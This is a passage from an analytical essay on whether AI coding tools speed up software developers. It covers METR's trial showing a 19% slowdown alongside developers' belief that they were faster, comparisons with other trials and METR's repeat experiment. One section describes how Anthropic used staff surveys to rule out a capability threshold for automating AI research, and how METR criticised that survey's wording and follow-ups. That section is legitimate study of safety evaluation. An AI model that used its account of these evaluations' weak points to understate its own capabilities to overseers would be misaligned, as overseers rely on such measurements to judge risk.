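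Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this. Some developers reported less effort with AI, though one noticed no difference. The jsdom maintainer enjoyed trying to get the agent to do repetitive work with minimal help, but didn't think it was faster. Goedecke values AI most when too tired to fix a bug alone, since slow progress is better than none. METR timed individual tasks, so it would have missed this kind of benefit. A developer who takes 19% longer on each task but can work 25% more hours in a week still completes more tasks.

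The trial itself may have encouraged too much use of AI. According to Newman, developers who said they had used AI as normal did only 70 of the 246 tasks. Those who had been experimenting did 119, and those who had used as much AI as possible did 57. The slowdown was smaller among the normal users, but they didn't get faster either. Burckhardt admits to being overeager, partly from wanting to learn Cursor.

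Burckhardt also blames the recordings and time tracking for what he calls "supervision mode", in which a developer watches one agent work instead of doing something else. METR did let developers work on several tasks at once, but the jsdom maintainer, too, recalls doing them one at a time. That maintainer now thinks it would be better to write detailed instructions, run agents on all nine AI-allowed tasks in parallel, and review each one's code while the others work. An agent that got stuck for half an hour would then delay the developer very little.

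### Which causes better models could remove

Unreliable output is the clearest example of a problem that better models could reduce. In the break-even condition, a higher acceptance rate makes more attempts worthwhile, and cleaner code increases the saving from each success. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of these projects without help. The agents' code still fell short because it typically lacked documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Better models could fix much of that and navigate large codebases more reliably. Agents that need less supervision would also free developers to do other work.

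The developers' familiarity with their code is part of the setting, and a better model wouldn't change it. But familiarity can't cause a slowdown by itself, because an expert who ignores the AI works at the same speed as before. It only limits how much time AI can save. Experts become slower when they spend too much time on unsuccessful attempts to use AI. If those attempts became rare, the slowdown could disappear even for the same experts on the same projects, though they would probably still gain less than developers new to the code.

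The projects' high standards are also part of the setting. They determine how good AI code has to be before a developer can submit it, so the same model could save time on a prototype and waste it on a compiler. Over-optimism is a habit of the users, but it would waste less time with a better model, because persisting would work more often. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025, many more developers were unwilling to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. That could reflect better tools, greater dependence on them, or both.

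A better model could recover some of a project's unwritten knowledge by inferring many conventions from the existing code and past reviews. It couldn't infer a reason that exists only in a maintainer's head, so someone would have to write that down, which also takes time. The jsdom maintainer judged that this kind of preparation wasn't worth the effort for nine tasks spread over a few weekends, but thought it could be for someone who used agents every day.

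## Why developers thought they were faster

The developers in METR's trial had forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24% on average. After the trial, each gave one overall estimate of the effect, and the average was a 20% cut. METR also asked 34 economics experts, mostly academics and PhD students, and 54 machine-learning experts, including people from leading AI companies, to predict the result. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', even though METR gave the experts detailed information about the design and the projects and offered them up to $50 (up to $100 for about a third of them) for an accurate forecast.

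| Whose belief | Time change | Speed factor | Overestimate of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before | −24% | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| Developers, after | −20% | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| Economics experts | −39% | 1.64 | 1.95 |
| METR's measurement | +19% | 0.84 | |

The last column divides the measured time by the believed time. After the trial, the developers thought tasks had taken 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but METR measured 1.19. The ratio is 1.49, so the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

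The evidence for this perception gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. On the log scale, METR's estimate is about two standard errors from no effect but almost five from the 20% cut in completion time that the developers reported. Even if AI had made no difference, they would have overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.25. Across METR's confidence interval, the factor ranges from about 1.3 to 1.7.

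The developers could tell big tasks from small ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 on AI-barred ones. But a correlation only measures whether tasks with longer forecasts tended to take longer, so it would have been the same if every AI-allowed task had taken twice as long. Knowing which tasks were bigger didn't help the developers judge how AI affected the time they took. They also kept track of their time accurately, so their mistake was in comparing how long tasks took with AI to how long they would have taken without it.

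### Why doing the work didn't correct the belief

Nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who wanted to check AI's effect had to compare different tasks. Each one completed about 15 on average, eight or nine with AI allowed and about seven without. With the scatter that Lijo found in task times (0.66 on AI-allowed tasks and 0.60 on the others), the standard error of such a developer's comparison is about

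$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66^2}{8.5} + \frac{0.60^2}{6.9}} \approx 0.32$$

That is nearly twice the size of the effect (0.172). If AI really added 19% to this developer's task times, even perfect records of those times could easily have shown anything from a 37% decrease to more than a doubling. METR could detect the slowdown only by pooling data from sixteen developers.

So it isn't surprising that individual developers were wrong. But if their errors had been random, some would have guessed too high and others too low, and the average would have been about right. The missing comparison explains why the developers didn't discover the slowdown, but something else has to explain why they tended to think they were faster.

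The best-supported explanation is that the developers relied on what they already believed. They expected AI to cut their task time by 24% and afterwards reported a 20% cut, which is about what one would see if they had learned almost nothing about AI's effect from the trial and fallen back on their original guess. The experts' forecasts fit this explanation too. The experts did none of the tasks, yet they overestimated the time saved by more than the developers did, so the error doesn't seem to depend on anything that happened during the work, though many of the experts had presumably used AI tools themselves.

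### Effort and memory

Another possible cause is that work feels faster when it takes less effort. METR's developers gave mixed reports about effort, but other developers often describe the benefit of AI as reduced effort. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and one participant said that dull jobs such as updating tests were "10x less effort". In both rounds, developers who thought that AI had improved their experience of the work also reported greater productivity gains. The reduced effort may have made them feel faster, but it could just as well be that AI actually helped some of them more than others. In the second round, developers whose main worry was dependence on the tools reported the highest gains, perhaps because they had gained the most or because they found it hardest to imagine working without AI.

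Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this idea, that people who like a tool just assume it saves them time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) covers 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was only 0.34, so one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but reported saving just 30 minutes a week, so they evidently distinguished liking the tool from saving time with it. Still, satisfaction isn't the same as low effort, and the time savings were also self-reported.

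Developers may also remember the successes better. Suppose ten tasks would each take an hour without AI. With AI, eight of them take 48 minutes and the other two take three hours. The total rises from 600 minutes to 744, or 24%, which is Lijo's figure for the rise in total hours in METR's trial. A developer who thought back to a typical task would report a 20% saving.

METR didn't test this, and its data don't fit the example very well. If most tasks had become quicker, the typical AI-allowed task should have been shorter than the typical AI-barred one, but Becker and colleagues found longer times with AI at nearly every point from the quickest tasks to the slowest. The AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder, which explains part of that difference. The example would also raise the geometric mean by only about 4%, compared with METR's estimate of 19%. Selective memory may well have contributed,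 but there is less evidence for it than for the effect of the developers' prior expectations.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

AI companies ask their employees much the same question that METR's developers got wrong, and sometimes rely on the answers to make safety decisions. Anthropic's safety policy long included a capability threshold that a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic used to rule this out with automated tests, but newer models passed most of them, so it relied increasingly on staff surveys. It published the survey results in system cards, its reports on each model's abilities and risks.

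| Model | Who answered | Reported uplift | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 2×, mean 3.2× | None thought it crossed the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff from a wider range of roles | Median 2×, mean 2.5×, range 1.3× to 8× | At first: 2 already, 3 likely within three months, 11 unlikely |
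| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 staff on replacement, a separate poll on uplift | Geometric mean about 4× | 1 already, 4 gave it a 50% chance with three months of work |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had the participants spend more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and taking notes before they estimated their uplift. Anthropic had decided in advance to rule out the threshold if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median uplift was below 3×. The median was 2×, which met the second condition, but a few very high answers raised the mean to 3.2×, which would not have met it.

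For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked sixteen respondents whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. Five initially said that this was likely or already possible, but some of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that, such as a very low estimate of their own productivity uplift. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its summary, Anthropic counted none of the sixteen as saying the model could become such a replacement.

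Anthropic skipped the follow-up for Mythos Preview, though it suspected the numbers would have gone down again. The 4× figure comes from a different survey, which asked technical staff to compare working with the model to working without AI.

These surveys weren't designed to measure a trend, even though their estimates rose from 2× to 4× in a matter of months. The median didn't change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but over the same interval Anthropic stopped focusing on its heaviest users, which it gives as context for the more modest estimates. The effects of a better model and a less enthusiastic group of respondents could easily have cancelled out. Anthropic also changed the kind of average it used. Mythos Preview's 4× is a geometric mean, which can't be higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so the figure would look even larger if Anthropic had used the ordinary mean, as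 it did for Opus 4.6.

It is also unclear what a person who answers "4×" is claiming. Suppose AI makes half of someone's work four times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The week's work then takes 62.5% of the time it used to, a speed factor of 1.6. Someone who thinks first of the half that AI sped up might still answer 4×, especially soon after getting a new model, before noticing how much of the week the other half now takes. Anthropic took the 4× seriously as a description of its employees' experience, but estimated the resulting gain in overall progress at less than 2×.

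In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic admits that it concentrated on positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that people had underrated.

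### METR's objections to the survey

Anthropic relied on the Opus 4.6 survey again in its February 2026 risk report, to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report in March and April 2026, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* mainly criticizes the questions because the lowest available answer on replacement was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was practically zero. Ruling out replacement requires distinguishing between the two, so METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

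METR also had concerns about pressure on the answers. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening lines that it was about whether the model needed ASL-4, a stricter level of Anthropic's safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could only reduce the number of such answers. METR considered these issues minor. It saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure.

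One of the five never answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one hadn't said. METR's updated review assumes that Anthropic will correct this.

METR also cited its own trials, in which developers had overrated AI, as a reason to doubt that employees can judge AI's effect on their work. If Anthropic's employees also overrate it, and most still don't think the model can replace a junior colleague, then their answers are stronger evidence against replacement than they first appear. The wording and the follow-ups, by contrast, would have made the model seem less capable. But estimating one's own speedup is a different skill from predicting what a model could do after three months of better tooling,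 and METR was especially sceptical of such predictions, at least from people who have spent little time with the model.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Instead of the survey, it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model having been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because AI that took over all the engineering and experiments could speed up progress enormously while humans still chose the research directions.

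### METR's own survey

METR also tried to write a better survey, which 349 people in technical work answered between February and April 2026. The largest group was academics and PhD students, with 129, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using AI agents for seven months.

The main innovation was to separate speed from value. A speed question asks how long someone's tasks would have taken without AI. A value question asks how much more useful the person's work has become, judged by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The two can be very far apart when AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up 10% of the working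 week and AI has no effect on the rest, the academic's speed factor is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

But without AI, the academic would never have built the website, and it may add very little to the research. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees answer in this way, comparing how long their current tasks take with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. They do some of those tasks only because AI made them easy. In an earlier study that included a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small improvements that people would typically have put off.

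METR asked about value in three ways: how many months it would take to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would have to hire instead, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4× to 2×, compared with 3× for speed. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher and was surprised only that the difference wasn't larger.

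On one of the value questions, respondents also gave figures for other years. The medians were 1.3× for March 2025, 2× for March 2026 and 2.5× as a forecast for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure matches its trial from that year, but it matches the developers' forecast of a 24% time saving, which is a speed factor of 1.32. The measured factor was 0.84, a slowdown. The agreement suggests that people remember early 2025 much as METR's developers mistakenly perceived it.

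METR acknowledges several weaknesses in the survey. It recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X, and its staff and their contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. Two of the questions about value should have given almost the same result but didn't. METR removed ten people, about 3% of the total, for implausible or contradictory answers. It also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR regards this as weak evidence of a large effect, partly because it used a language model to estimate the salaries and partly because employers get most of the benefit from faster work.

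The most informative check was on the extreme answers, from seven respondents who had put their gain in value at 10× or more on at least two questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It had doubts about two others, whose descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

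METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that these employees knew about the 2025 trial and had adjusted their estimates towards the truth. It also considers that they might have adjusted too far, or that their work differs from that of the other groups.

### Can a correction factor rescue self-reports?

The developers in 2025 overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, so a forecaster might want to divide every later self-report by 1.5. That would reduce Anthropic's 4× to 2.7× and the median of 3× in METR's survey to 2×.

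The first problem is that one result can't determine the form of the correction. METR often describes the error as about 40 percentage points of time, and a forecaster could equally well add those points back. Someone who reports a speed factor of 2 believes that tasks take 50% as long with AI. Adding 39 points gives 89%, a speed factor of only 1.1. Both methods turn the developers' 1.25 into the measured 0.84, but they disagree about everything larger:

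| Reported speed | Divide by 1.49 | Add 39 points of time |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 3× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| 4× | 2.7× | 1.6× |

The gap between 1.6× and 2.7× is as large as many of the disagreements the correction is supposed to settle. Comparing surveys with experiments across the literature doesn't help much either. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, concludes that the reported effects are often positive but depend on how researchers measure and report them. METR observes that surveys tend to find larger gains than experiments. It also notes that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later. Some of the difference is probably due to improvements in AI.

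Users may also have become better at judging AI's effect, in part because a larger effect is easier to detect. A developer with 15 tasks can't detect a 19% slowdown, because the comparison has a standard error of about 0.32 on a log scale. A true doubling of speed is 0.69 on that scale, and a fourfold speedup is 1.39, more than four standard errors. One person with ordinary records should be able to notice effects that large, so prior expectations should matter less. People in 2026 also have more practice with agents, and many have heard of METR's trial.

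But that argument holds only if people still do some comparable work without AI. METR's trial required its developers to do some tasks without AI, in the same project and during the same months as the tasks where they could use it. Almost no one gets such a good comparison in normal work, and the developers still misjudged the effect. An engineer who now uses AI for nearly everything has to rely on memories of how long things used to take. No one has yet shown that users have become better at judging AI's effect on their speed. The low answers from METR's staff are a hint that they have, but METR hasn't measured the staff's true uplift.

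The errors in newer self-reports may also have a different source. In the 2025 trial, developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't inflate the speedup by taking on jobs that only made sense with it. Employees in 2026 can inflate it this way. In METR's website example, a 3.9× gain in speed could be accurate and still mean little for the research. A correction factor from the 2025 trial can't account for this, because the problem was mostly absent there.

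Another approach is to have a language model, rather than the user, estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. The model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person actually spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5× to 13×. METR thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower and calls the result a soft upper bound. The method doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it includes only the tasks that people gave to Claude Code, and the time without AI is still an estimate.

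According to METR, its 2025 trial is the only study that collected both self-reports and experimental measurements of the same effect from the same people. Any correction factor for the 2026 surveys is therefore based on sixteen developers using early 2025 tools. That evidence makes it reasonable to discount a reported 4× gain, but it is too limited to give a corrected figure.

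## Why other trials found speedups

Most earlier experiments with AI coding tools found that programmers worked faster with them. The best known took place among freelancers in 2022, at three large companies in 2022 and 2023, and at Google in 2024. All of them tested weaker tools than METR's developers had, so better tools can't explain why they found speedups and METR didn't. They differed from METR's trial in their tasks, participants and outcome measures.

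### Timing a set task

The first version of GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested it on 95 freelancers from Upwork, giving Copilot to 45 of them chosen at random. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript and was timed until the code passed all twelve of the tests provided. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

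Thirty-five people in each group finished the task, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. Those with Copilot took 56% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%), which made them about 2.3 times as fast. Leaving out the 25 people who didn't finish could bias the result, though completion rates were similar in the two groups.

A bigger problem is the task, which was to write a basic web server. Becker and colleagues object that this is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code the model learned from. Participants didn't have to find their way around an existing project or satisfy a reviewer. Peng and colleagues didn't study the quality of the code, and some of them worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

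Peng and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the gain, so their trial, like METR's, allows a comparison between self-reports and a measured effect. Participants guessed too low, at 35% on average. The group without Copilot, which had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave the same average as the group that had used it, which fits the idea that people mostly report what they expected. The underestimate also counts against applying a standard discount to self-reports, since a discount would have made these estimates less accurate.

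*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) tested 96 Google engineers on a more realistic task. They received ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service for logging messages, which also meant updating the build files and tests. They knew Google's systems but not this code. Half could use autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a tool that edits code in response to a written request.

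The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority, coding hours and use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant, but the adjusted one wasn't. By chance, the AI group had more people who coded for at least five hours a day (44%, against 28% in the other group), and those people tended to be faster with or without AI. The tools probably saved time, but the trial leaves some doubt, and Google was testing its own product.

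Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between this result and METR's. On the log scale, METR's estimate is 0.17 and Google's is −0.24, a difference of 0.41. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{0.080^2 + 0.14^2} \approx 0.16$$

so the two results are about 2.6 standard errors apart. Something about the settings probably mattered.

### Counting pull requests at work

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to help decide whether to adopt Copilot. They randomly chose which developers got access first, and the developers did their normal work during the trials. Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

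The estimated gains were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Cui and colleagues also describe another Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was −39%, but the standard error was 37 percentage points. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

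These figures are for people who took up Copilot because of the trial, not for everyone who got access. Many of those with access ignored it at first. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the effect of offering Copilot:

$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{difference in the share using it}}$$

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, and the estimated effect on users over that period was 22%. This implies that use differed between the groups by about 18 percentage points on average. (The 27% figure covers a longer period and gives more weight to weeks when the difference in use was large.) Dividing by 0.18 to estimate the effect on users is legitimate, but it multiplies any chance error by more than five. For Microsoft and Accenture together, the offer itself raised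 pull requests by 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6, so the effect could have been zero.

METR also measured the effect of access to AI, but its developers used AI on most of the tasks where they were allowed to, so scaling up the result in the same way would change it little.

At Microsoft, users who had been employed for less than the median time, which was between two and four years, completed 39% more pull requests, while longer-serving users completed 13% more. That difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of being offered the tool differed more clearly, at +15% for newer staff and −5% for longer-serving staff, though part of that gap may reflect greater use among newer staff. METR's developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they were more like the longer-serving group.

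Not every field trial found a gain in output. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024) combined a randomized trial at a large software company with a three-week diary study. Regular use made developers see the tools as more useful and enjoyable but did not increase their trust in the code. A later Microsoft study that Butler co-authored lists the trial among those that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

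### When a count rises without more work

A pull request has no fixed size. Suppose a developer makes eight changes in a 40-hour week and submits each as one pull request. One adds a search page, which involves the database, the server and the page itself. After getting an AI tool, the developer splits this change into three pull requests. The week's work is the same, but the count rises 25%, from eight to ten.

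The number of pull requests can rise even when work gets slower. If AI also made every change take 19% longer, the same work would take 47.6 hours instead of 40. The developer would then submit about 8.4 pull requests per 40 hours, still 5% more than before.

Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company because teams have conventions about it. That is plausible for an autocomplete tool in 2022. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request also rose by about 10%, so there was no sign of worse code. At Accenture, however, developers ran 92% more builds (attempts to turn code into a working program), but the build success rate fell by 17%. The developers may have been accepting suggestions and then running builds to test them, which raises the number of builds without necessarily producing more software.

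The choice of measure is a problem throughout this research. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach found 187 different markers of productivity or related outcomes, while a typical study used five. Two studies with conflicting results on "productivity" may therefore have measured different things.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, show how much the choice matters by applying several measures to the same developers. They used GitHub activity and Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 people, and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. These are the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

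| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software. The same agents' effect looks transformative when measured in lines of code but modest when measured in releases.

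Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which software passes through stages, and each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of *A* and human effort doesn't change, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + 1 - \theta\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

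Here *θ* describes how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* describes how easily more code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. With an illustrative *θ* of 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%. People still have to review the code and decide what to release.

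But wordier code would produce some of the same pattern. If an agent writes 60 lines where a person would have written 20, the extra 40 wouldn't lead to more releases even without a bottleneck. The table can't distinguish between the two explanations.

People may also adopt a tool just when they are becoming busier. To estimate this bias, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. They treat this as an upper limit on the bias. A bias of that size would explain less than half of the 109% rise in commits, but a similar bias could account for much of the 20% rise in releases.

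### Work that people do only because of AI

Timing a fixed list of tasks has the opposite weakness: it misses work that people take on only when AI makes it easy enough. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) gives examples from Microsoft, which rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. One employee reported making "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past", such as splitting a huge test project into five files.

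Suppose the job takes three hours by hand and one hour with AI. An engineer who would do it only with AI presumably values it at between one and three hours of other work, so the gain is worth between zero and two hours. METR's method would count none of that gain if the job wasn't on the list, while counting pull requests would give the job the same weight as any other. The true gain is somewhere between, unless the engineer misjudges how long the job will take or how useful it is.

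Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. They compared these engineers' output with a forecast based on colleagues who never used either tool. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain over older AI tools, not over working without AI. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, as expected.

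They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use it. This is weaker evidence, because someone who spends a week in meetings will use a coding agent less and merge less code. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

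More output can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites team records in which code-review time rose by 441%. An increase in review time can mean that reviewers spend more hours on the code or that the code waits longer for a reviewer. Only the extra hours directly add labour, but a count of merged pull requests doesn't account for either the hours or the wait.

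The evidence on whether AI tools cause problems later is mixed. Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with projects that didn't. *Agentic Much?* (2026) summarises their result as faster development in the first two months, with code complexity and warnings from automated checks increasing over time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues saw no clear fading of the gains at Microsoft over four months, though they didn't measure complexity. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, people who later worked on code written with AI did about as well as those who worked on code written without it.

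### Trials with newer assistants

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that found no clear time saving from AI, even though the participants were new to the material. In the trial, 52 developers learned Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Most were junior, and all had used Python weekly for at least a year, according to InfoQ (2026). They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

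*How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills* reports a trial by Anthropic in which the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI. Participants who left all the coding to the assistant finished somewhat faster but learned less. These results are somewhat more credible because Anthropic, as an AI company, had little commercial reason to want them.

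The trial counts against any simple claim that AI saves time whenever the code is unfamiliar. But its participants knew they were supposed to be learning, and a quiz at the end gives people a reason to read code they might otherwise just accept. With only 52 people, the trial could also have missed a moderate time saving.

Trials of agents are scarcer. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot with an agent called OpenHands. The participants were 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents, according to RDEL's newsletter article *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*. The agent reduced the effort tasks required and completed some that participants might not have managed. But nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show whether using either tool is better than working without AI. Some of the researchers worked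 for All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, but considers the result only very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

### Which differences matter

| Participants | Code | Outcome | Change with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 freelancers | New toy server | Time | −56% (−89% to −21%) |
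| 96 Google engineers | Existing, unfamiliar | Time | −21% (−40% to +3%) |
| 4,867 company developers | Employers' projects | Weekly pull requests | +26% (+6% to +46%) |
| 52 mostly junior developers | New, unfamiliar library | Time | About two minutes less, not significant |
| 16 open-source developers | Own mature projects | Time | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

In the trials at the three companies, researchers counted output instead of timing tasks, which may explain part of the gap between those results and METR's. It can't explain the gap between METR's result and those of the freelancer and Google trials, because researchers timed tasks in those too.

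In those two trials, however, a task was complete once the code passed its tests. METR's developers also had to satisfy reviewers on documentation, tests and style, where AI agents tended to fall short. The two trials did not time this extra work, which probably explains a good part of the disagreement. However, no trial has timed the same tasks both to passing tests and to reviewers' approval.

Another likely reason is that AI helps less when developers know the code well. METR found a larger slowdown on tasks its developers knew well, Google's engineers were working on code they hadn't seen before, and newer staff at Microsoft seem to have benefited more from being offered Copilot. Each of these is weak evidence on its own, and Shen and Tamkin's trial is evidence against this explanation.

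Michels and colleagues propose a slightly different explanation, that AI helps with new code but the gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. They acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this. Their explanation doesn't fit the existing trials very well, since Google's engineers saved time on existing company code and Shen and Tamkin's participants saved almost none on new code. How well the developer knows the code may matter more than its age.

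The type of tool may matter too. Copilot seems to have helped developers at Microsoft even though they accepted only about a quarter of its suggestions, while Cursor didn't help METR's developers, who accepted up to 44%. A developer can reject an autocomplete suggestion by continuing to type, so a bad suggestion wastes much less time than an agent's failed attempt. Autocomplete can therefore save more time overall despite a lower success rate. To test this, researchers would have to give developers autocomplete, an agent or no AI on comparable tasks.

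These differences make it doubtful that METR's slowdown applies to programmers in general, which weakens the second premise of the argument against AI speeding up its own research. The earlier reanalysis of METR's data may also have understated how much results vary between trials. On the log scale, the time changes for METR, Google and the freelancers are 0.17, −0.24 and −0.82. Their standard deviation is about 0.5, compared with the 0.22 and 0.31 that the reanalysis used. Three trials are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of that spread is due to chance.

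A better test would randomize AI access for the same developers on both familiar and unfamiliar code, and hold all finished work to the same standard. If results varied as much as they did in METR's trial, the test would need around 1,250 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between AI's effects on the two kinds of code. That is about five times as many tasks as METR's developers completed.

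## Why the repeat with newer tools gave no clear answer

The first trial found a 19% slowdown with the tools of early 2025, so it can't establish the third premise, that the slowdown holds for later tools too. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 to see how AI's effect on productivity was changing, but by February 2026 it had decided that the data gave "an unreliable signal". In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) attributed this mainly to a sharp rise in developers who didn't want to work without AI.

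### What the second experiment found

METR collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. For each task, METR again randomly chose whether developers could use AI. The tools now included agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

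| Developers | Time change (95% interval) | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
| 47 new recruits | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 |

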